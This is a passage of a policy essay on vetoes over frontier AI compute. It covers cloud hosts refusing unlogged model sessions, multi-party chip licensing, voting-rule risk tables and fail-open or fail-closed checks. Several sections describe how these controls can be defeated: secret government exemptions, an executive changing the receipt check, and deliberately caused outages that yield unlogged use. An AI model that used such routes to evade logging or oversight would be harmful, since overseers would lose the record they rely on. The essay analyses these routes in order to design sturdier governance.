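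Farrell and Newman stress that a government needs domestic institutions to exploit central companies, but the Nvidia episode suggests that a president may sometimes need only phone calls. Governments can also acquire more formal control. Boyle and colleagues note that Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel reportedly gave Trump a veto over major strategic decisions.

Companies don't always give in, however. Anthropic rejected the Defense Department's terms and went to court when the government retaliated. Huang's success over the H20 chip shows that a company can also influence the president. But this isn't very reassuring if the company is supposed to check the president, because a company and a government that regularly do each other favours both have reason to overlook each other's unlogged sessions.

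### Who can refuse the refusing party?

A cloud host can refuse a developer, but the host's own suppliers could in principle refuse the host. The host buys chips from Nvidia, which depends on TSMC to make them. Some steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies, according to a summary of Sastry and colleagues' work by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. If a host exempted its own staff from logging, Nvidia could in principle refuse its next order.

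In practice, Nvidia would first have to learn about the exemption, and the host could keep using the chips it already had. Amazon and Google could also use chips they design themselves. The whole chain of enforcement may fail at once if the president seeks the exemption, since Amazon, Google and Nvidia are all American companies.

Courts and legislatures can punish a party that refuses, even if they have nothing to withhold from it. The threat of a fine or a prison sentence may deter an executive, but it is less likely to deter one who expects to control the courts within a year.

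Sastry and colleagues describe another possibility, a speculative scheme in which AI chips begin a large job only after several parties have signed it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. The signatories might include regulators, independent auditors and an international body. Sastry and colleagues think this could spread power, because no one could start a dangerous job alone. They also warn that it could "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto, and that well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects in other fields.

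If three parties must sign off on each job, a plotter needs all three to let a secret job through, but any one of them can block a legitimate job. Adding signatories therefore protects against favouritism and increases the risk of obstruction.

### A secret exemption, a late receipt and a silent check

The veto can make power more concentrated if the government can secretly exempt itself. Suppose a law requires every cloud host to refuse unlogged use of frontier models. The interior ministry then orders the hosts to accept its own sessions without receipts and forbids them to disclose the order. Before the law, the ministry's opponents could also use these models without leaving an entry in a log. Now only the ministry can, which gives it an advantage even though its models are no better than before. If it can also read the log, it learns how its opponents use AI.

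The ministry may have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a public entry could reveal a police investigation. That justifies restricting who can read the entry, but not omitting it.

In a second example, a host sells its own AI model and rents computing to a rival developer, which must send a receipt every hour. The log operator is slow one day, and the receipt arrives a minute late. The host immediately suspends the rival's account, and some of the rival's customers switch to the host's model. It might be hard to prove that the host acted in bad faith, because honest technical mistakes happen, as GlobalSign found with its invalid receipts.

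The host has gained commercial power, but the rival can at least see when the host uses it. The rival can show a court the receipt and ask how the host treated other customers whose receipts were a minute late.

Sastry and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, that a host will have reason to grant too much access because it wants profit. They would prefer regulators to make the decisions and hosts to carry them out, which they compare to shutting down an online drug market that has broken the law. A host with discretion can be strict with a rival and lenient with its best customer. Taking the decision away from the host would help with both problems, but it would do nothing about a regulator who wanted an exemption.

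In the last example, the chief executive of a company that builds models and owns its data centres plans to seize power. He has the receipt check changed so that it accepts every session from one group of machines. No customer loses service, so nobody complains, and all the proofs on the log still work. His plan doesn't require excluding anyone, as long as the party responsible for refusing sessions stays silent.

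He could have run the same sessions without a log, so the veto hasn't given him any new abilities. But it may have made him less likely to be caught. Suppose that without a log, the company's directors would order inspections with a 30% chance of finding the secret machines. If they see a clean log and cut back inspections until the chance is only 10%, the plot is safer than it would have been with no log. Directors who kept up the inspections would avoid this problem.

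### The safeguards that Sastry and colleagues propose

Sastry and colleagues warn that more central authority over large-scale computing would mean more control over "an increasingly crucial economic and political resource". Attackers might take over a mechanism for disabling chips remotely, or steal the records that regulators collect. Companies might try to capture the regulator. In the longer run, they write, centralised power has often suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and produced bad economic decisions. They think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

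They propose five safeguards:

- Leave small-scale AI and ordinary computing out of the rules.
- Protect privacy, for example with technology that tells a regulator only whether a user has complied.
- Use controls on computing only for harms that are too large to deal with afterwards.
- Review the controls and thresholds regularly.
- Set legal limits on what the regulator may do, along with procedures for challenging it.

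The legal limits would restrict which controls a regulator can impose, what information it can demand and which companies it can regulate. The procedures include public consultation, judicial review, internal inspectors, public reports and whistleblower protection. Sastry and colleagues would write these into statute where possible.

Together, these measures would help a developer that a host or regulator had treated unfairly, and would limit how much the holder of the veto could learn about other people's work. They are less useful against a secret exemption, because a court can't review an order that nobody knows about, and a head of state may be able to dismiss an inspector. Protection for whistleblowers probably helps most here, because at least one engineer usually has to change the receipt check. But it works only if that engineer is willing to speak to someone independent who will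 listen.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* summarises a paper by nineteen authors for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, which would be subject to such rules. In the summary, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion of this connection "healthy" and say that some things are better left ungoverned. The nineteen authors disagree about which of the full paper's proposals, if any, would be desirable.

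### When the argument goes through

A rough calculation can show when a veto would do more harm than good. Let:

- T be the chance that someone seizes power through unlogged use of a frontier model in the next ten years, if nobody refuses such use
- c be the share of that risk that comes from people who could command the refusing party
- e be the share of the remaining risk that refusal would prevent
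- b be the extra chance that someone seizes power because of the veto, by misusing it or hiding behind a clean log

Refusal lowers the overall risk if

e(1 − c)T > b

The numbers in the table are invented, and T is 2% throughout.

| Refusing party | c | e | Risk prevented | Risk added (b) | Change in total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent host, with legal limits on refusal | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70% | 0.10% | −0.60% |
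| Host that also builds frontier models | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.30% | 0.20% | −0.10% |
| Chip lock under one government's control | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32% | 0.50% | +0.18% |

In the last row, the lock would stop 80% of the plots by people who don't control it, compared with 50% for a host. It would still increase the total risk, because most of the people likely to attempt a coup could command the lock, and it would give them a new power over everyone else's chips. If b were 0.2% instead of 0.5%, the lock would reduce the total risk.

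The calculation covers only seizures of power, not commercial abuses such as the suspension over a late receipt, which might be far more common. It also treats b as fixed, though a government that was already weakening its courts could misuse a veto more easily.

The veto deepens the concentration of power when it is a new power, the people most likely to seize power can command its holder, and the holder can grant exemptions in secret. A president who controlled the licences for every AI chip would meet all three conditions. The concern doesn't apply when the person who might seize power is an executive at a developer that rents all its computing from an independent host, provided that the host could already cut the developer off and the law narrows its reasons for doing so. The host then gains little new power, while the executive loses a way to use the model in secret.

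## Ways to divide or bind the veto

The holder of a veto can abuse it by refusing someone who has logged everything properly (wrongful refusal) or by letting a favoured user through without a receipt (concealment). The proposed remedies either divide the veto among several parties or bind its holder with rules. Several of them make one abuse harder but the other easier.

### Separating the three jobs

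Access logging involves writing the rule, running the log, and refusing unlogged use. For several years Google did all three for web certificates. For AI, these roles could be split so that no single organization controls the whole process. A standards body could write the rule, an independent company could run the log, and a cloud host could check the log's receipts and refuse any use that lacks one.

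It is especially important that the developer doesn't hold the log's signing key. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that seals records of AI agents' actions. The system caught all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. If a developer held the key to its own access log, an executive could obtain a valid receipt for an entry that never reached the log.

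An outside operator could do the same as a favour. The refusing party should therefore keep the receipts and later ask for proof that the entries are in the log. Requiring receipts from two operators, as Chrome does, would also help, but a single refusing party could still conceal a session by ignoring a missing receipt.

### Three votes out of five

Suppose five parties share the veto, and each has a 0.1 chance of being captured, independently of the others. These numbers are invented.

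If any one of five parties can refuse a session, one captured party is enough for a wrongful refusal. If each party has an independent 0.1 chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Concealment requires capturing all five, because any honest party would refuse the session, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

If three must agree to refuse, wrongful refusal requires three captured parties. So does concealment, since the two remaining honest parties would be one vote short. The chance that at least three are captured is

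10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The last two columns of the table add a 0.05 chance that one government commands every party.

| Votes needed to refuse | Wrongful refusal | Concealment | Wrongful refusal, shared government | Concealment, shared government |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single holder | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.44 | 0.050 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.050 |
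| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.13 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.050 | 0.44 |

The three-vote rule cuts each danger to about a twelfth of its level with a single holder if the parties are independent, but only to two-fifths with the shared government. These figures somewhat overstate the dangers, because three parties captured by three different people might not cooperate.

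Someone who feared concealment more than wrongful refusal might prefer a two-vote rule, which makes good sense if the parties are independent. But if they share a government, the rule lowers the chance of concealment only from 0.058 to 0.050 and more than doubles the chance of wrongful refusal. No voting rule can bring either chance below 0.05 if one government might command all the parties.

Choosing the parties more carefully would help more. If the government could command only two of the five, it would still need one of the other three, and the chance that at least one of them is captured is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. Each danger would then fall to about 0.022 under the three-vote rule.

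### Do five independent parties exist?

The obvious candidates, Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, fail this test because they are all American, they all have a financial interest in frontier developers, and several share TSMC as a supplier. Counting them as five independent votes would be a mistake, particularly after the president's part in the reversal by Nvidia's board.

A better panel might include an American regulator, a European regulator, a nonprofit evaluator, a university in a third country and a cloud host with no stake in a developer. No more than two should answer to the same government. Such a panel is possible, but Congress would have to let foreign organisations help decide whether American data centres may run.

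Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a similar problem, in which several states jointly set the rules that AI chips enforce. They expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules, because other states could otherwise outvote them and slow down the chips they mainly use, or press them to share their technology. The same demand would be dangerous in access logging, because the US government could exempt itself if no refusal could take effect without its consent.

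Aarne and Petrie also suggest that some multinational companies might have enough bargaining power to get a vote. If one of them were a frontier developer, it would vote on whether to refuse its own executives.

### Several signatures on one licence

Joint cryptographic authorisation would build the voting rule into the chip. With a lock like Petrie's, which stops a chip when its licence runs out, it could work as follows.

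1. The chip generates a random number. The data centre sends it to five authorisers, along with proof that the machine has loaded the logging program.
2. Each authoriser checks the proof and the machine's recent receipts.
3. Those who are satisfied sign a licence for that number.
4. The chip runs if at least three have signed.

The authorisers could instead each hold a fragment of a single key and use the fragments together to produce one ordinary signature. The chip would then need no extra circuits to count votes.

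When a chip needs a licence, an authoriser who is offline counts as refusing, which is not true of a vote to refuse. Suppose each of five authorisers is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, at least one will be missing 4.9% of the time, or about 18 days a year. If three are enough, the chip will be blocked for about five minutes a year. Real failures may coincide, as they did when two of Google's logs on shared infrastructure stopped accepting certificates at the same time.

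Published proposals mostly address uses other than access logging. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that several parties approve a frontier training run before it begins. The scheme Sastry and colleagues describe would also cover the riskiest uses of finished models. People could review a few training runs a year by hand, but access logging would need automatic approval because a developer may have thousands of privileged sessions a month.

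Aarne and Petrie consider a design in which a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. Users would lose service only if every state refused them a licence, so the design protects them well against wrongful refusal. But it would enforce logging poorly, because a single captured state could license unlogged use. The last row of the table covers this design and gives a 0.41 chance of concealment even if the states are independent.

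Countries that distrust each other could each supply a processor to guard the same chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10%. The arrangement would make a hidden backdoor less useful, but either side's processor could stop the chip. The countries would also need an enclosure that they all trusted, or several nested enclosures.

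None of this is close to deployment. Ansari rates joint control of training runs as "speculative", one step below Petrie's lock, and finds no prototype. Researchers still must work out who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, and what happens if one stops responding. Petrie's paper leaves approval by several parties to future work.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that new chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. A cloud host could introduce joint approval much earlier, in the software that gives customers access to its machines, but this would cover only its own data centres.

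### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes any such lock. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He pointed out that Nvidia's chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

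His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it undermined users' trust. Two agencies would each have held half of every spare key, but both belonged to the same government, so dividing control this way did little to reassure people who distrusted that government.

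Requiring three independent signatures partly answers Reber's objection, since a thief would need more than one key. It wouldn't help if the lock itself had a flaw, because every chip would have the same flaw and nobody could replace the circuits. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist, but the technical point is sound. That is a good reason to keep locks out of chips for hospitals and radar, and to try joint approval in a data centre's software first.

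### A rule that looks only at receipts

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an almost unbound veto. A central authority would renew each chip's licence and could refuse because of current risk levels, the owner's legal status or poor compliance with safety rules. That flexibility would be useful in a crisis, but it would also give the authority plenty of excuses to cut off an opponent.

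A narrow rule could require the enforcer to allow any session with valid receipts from two recognised operators and refuse all others. The enforcer would publish the program that applies the rule, and anyone could run it on the same receipts to check the result. Because the rule depends only on the receipts and not on who the user is, a refusal for any other reason would be a visible breach.

Inspectors could test for favouritism by trying to start sessions without receipts on randomly chosen machines. If a host had secretly exempted 100 of its 10,000 machines, testing 300 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one exemption. They would need a complete list of machines, and the host mustn't know which ones they will test. Even then, they would miss an exemption that applied only to one executive's account.

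Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet", which allows rules to become more permissive but never stricter. It would prevent the holder of a veto from adding a political test. But it would allow an exemption for the president, because that makes the rule more permissive. The ratchet could also prevent engineers from fixing a flaw in the original check.

### Appeals and a duty to serve

Whoever refuses a user should immediately tell them which receipt was missing or invalid. The user could then fix an honest mistake quickly by obtaining another receipt and starting again. An appeal could deal with compensation later, as in the earlier example of the host that suspended a rival over a receipt that was one minute late.

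This works only if some log operator will issue the new receipt. The law therefore needs to require operators to record every properly formatted entry, and to require the company that can refuse service to serve everyone who complies. Lawmakers have long placed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. The law would still have to let a host drop customers who don't pay or who attack its network.

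A host could get around the duty by quoting an absurdly high price or claiming to have no chips available. The second excuse would be plausible during a chip shortage. Regulators could require hosts to publish prices and keep a queue, but that would mean supervising much of each host's business.

A duty to serve anyone with a receipt fits developers less well. It might, for example, have forced Anthropic to accept the military uses it refused. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the duty only to hosts and chip authorisers, or by stating that a receipt doesn't override a developer's published limits on use.

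Neither remedy does much about concealment, because nobody appeals against a favour.

### An expiry date

A fixed expiry would force lawmakers to reconsider the veto before it became permanent. They would also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on a replacement. If the check ends, anyone who wants secrecy has a reason to obstruct the renewal, but if every chip locks instead, a single hold-out can demand almost anything in return for agreeing.

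Aarne and Petrie offer a partial answer for chips. Every party must sign each new set of rules, which lasts perhaps three months. If the parties can't agree on a new set, a majority can extend the old one, so no single party can shut everything down. With only three parties, though, two could still withhold the extension and make demands of the third. Some parties might also agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones for their own chips.

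In another design by Aarne and Petrie, a chip whose rules had expired would still run small jobs. They compare this minimum to a bill of rights, because no later rule could take it away. It would protect ordinary users during a deadlock, but they think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

Lawmakers could let a cloud host's power to refuse service expire while keeping the duty to log. Honest developers would keep logging, and everyone would know the date from which unlogged use became easier.

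### Failing open or failing closed

Every check breaks sometimes. If it fails open, use continues without receipts until someone repairs it. If it fails closed, use stops.

Chrome's 70-day switch-off fails open, which is tolerable for certificates because an ordinary CA has little to gain from secrecy.

A developer's executive may have much more to gain, and is well placed to cause an outage. The developer runs the machines that request the receipts, so the executive could have someone unplug a cable, overload a server or install a faulty update. If the check fails open, the secret session can begin without an answer from the five parties who share the veto, even if all of them are honest. In the earlier formula, q, the chance that unlogged use works, rises almost to 1 for anyone who can break the check.

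A time limit on each outage isn't enough. If the system allows six hours without receipts each time it fails, an insider who causes one outage a week gets 312 hours of unlogged use in a year. An allowance of six hours for the whole year would prevent most of that unlogged use.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests storing several licences on each chip to prevent interruptions. This has the same drawback as long licences, because a month's supply would let an insider keep using the chip for up to a month before any authoriser could stop it.

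Failing closed, which means blocking access when the check breaks, stops anyone from evading the check by causing an outage, but it also blocks honest users. A developer that earns $200 million a day would lose about $83 million in sales if the check were down for a total of ten hours in a year. A saboteur could also stop the developer's work by attacking the authorisers.

O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity instead of stopping, and Ansari describes a scheme that would cut performance to 1%. Even 1% may be too much, because a developer with 500,000 chips would keep as much computing power as 5,000 chips at full speed, slightly more than the secret project in the earlier cloud example needed.

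The best compromise is probably to stop only privileged sessions during a logging outage. Ordinary customers could continue with standard safeguards while the developer saved their entries for the log. The developer would lose some research time but few sales, and an executive would gain nothing by deliberately disconnecting the log. Only the developer's gateway could apply this rule, because a chip can't detect whether the safeguards are on. Outsiders would therefore have to inspect the gateway, and the chip lock would need a single setting for everyone.

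### Emergencies and secret work

The table compares the other remedies on their practical costs.

| Remedy | Cost | Delay | In an emergency | For confidential work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the three jobs | extra staff and contracts | seconds for a receipt | a log outage can block use | the operator can store a sealed entry |
| Three of five must agree | five secure offices and sets of keys | depends on the third party to reply | works with two parties offline | five organisations learn that something ran |
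| Receipt-only rule | very low | milliseconds | no room for exceptions | the check reveals nothing about the work |
| Notice and appeal | lawyers and an arbiter | hours to months | usually too slow | may need a closed hearing |
| Duty to serve | less choice of customers | none | can't move a hospital up the queue | nobody has to explain the purpose |
| Fixed expiry | repeated negotiations | none until renewal | the rule may lapse mid-crisis | no effect |

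Suppose hackers attack a hospital's network while the log is down, and the defenders need a model without its cyber safeguards. Two of the five parties could sign a four-hour emergency pass. Each would publish its signature immediately, and the session's entry would be added to the log once it was working again. In the invented example, there is a 0.081 chance that at least two parties are captured and could abuse the pass, but they would leave a public record unless they also broke the publishing rule.

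Police and intelligence agencies will want to keep some sessions secret for longer. An agency could submit a sealed entry, which puts only a hash of the text in the public log. It would add a long random number to the text before hashing, so that outsiders couldn't identify the entry by hashing likely guesses. A court or inspector could later demand the original text and check it against the hash. Outsiders could still tell roughly how busy the agency had been from the number of sealed entries.

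Armed forces often run models on networks with no outside connection. Petrie notes that a chip's lock would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which might worry the operators of a data centre that is meant to send out nothing. A courier could carry the numbers out and bring the licences back. But the defence ministry would still have to let outside organisations decide whether its chips could run, and it might well refuse. If lawmakers then exempted its closed networks, a head of state could use them to run a model without leaving a log entry.
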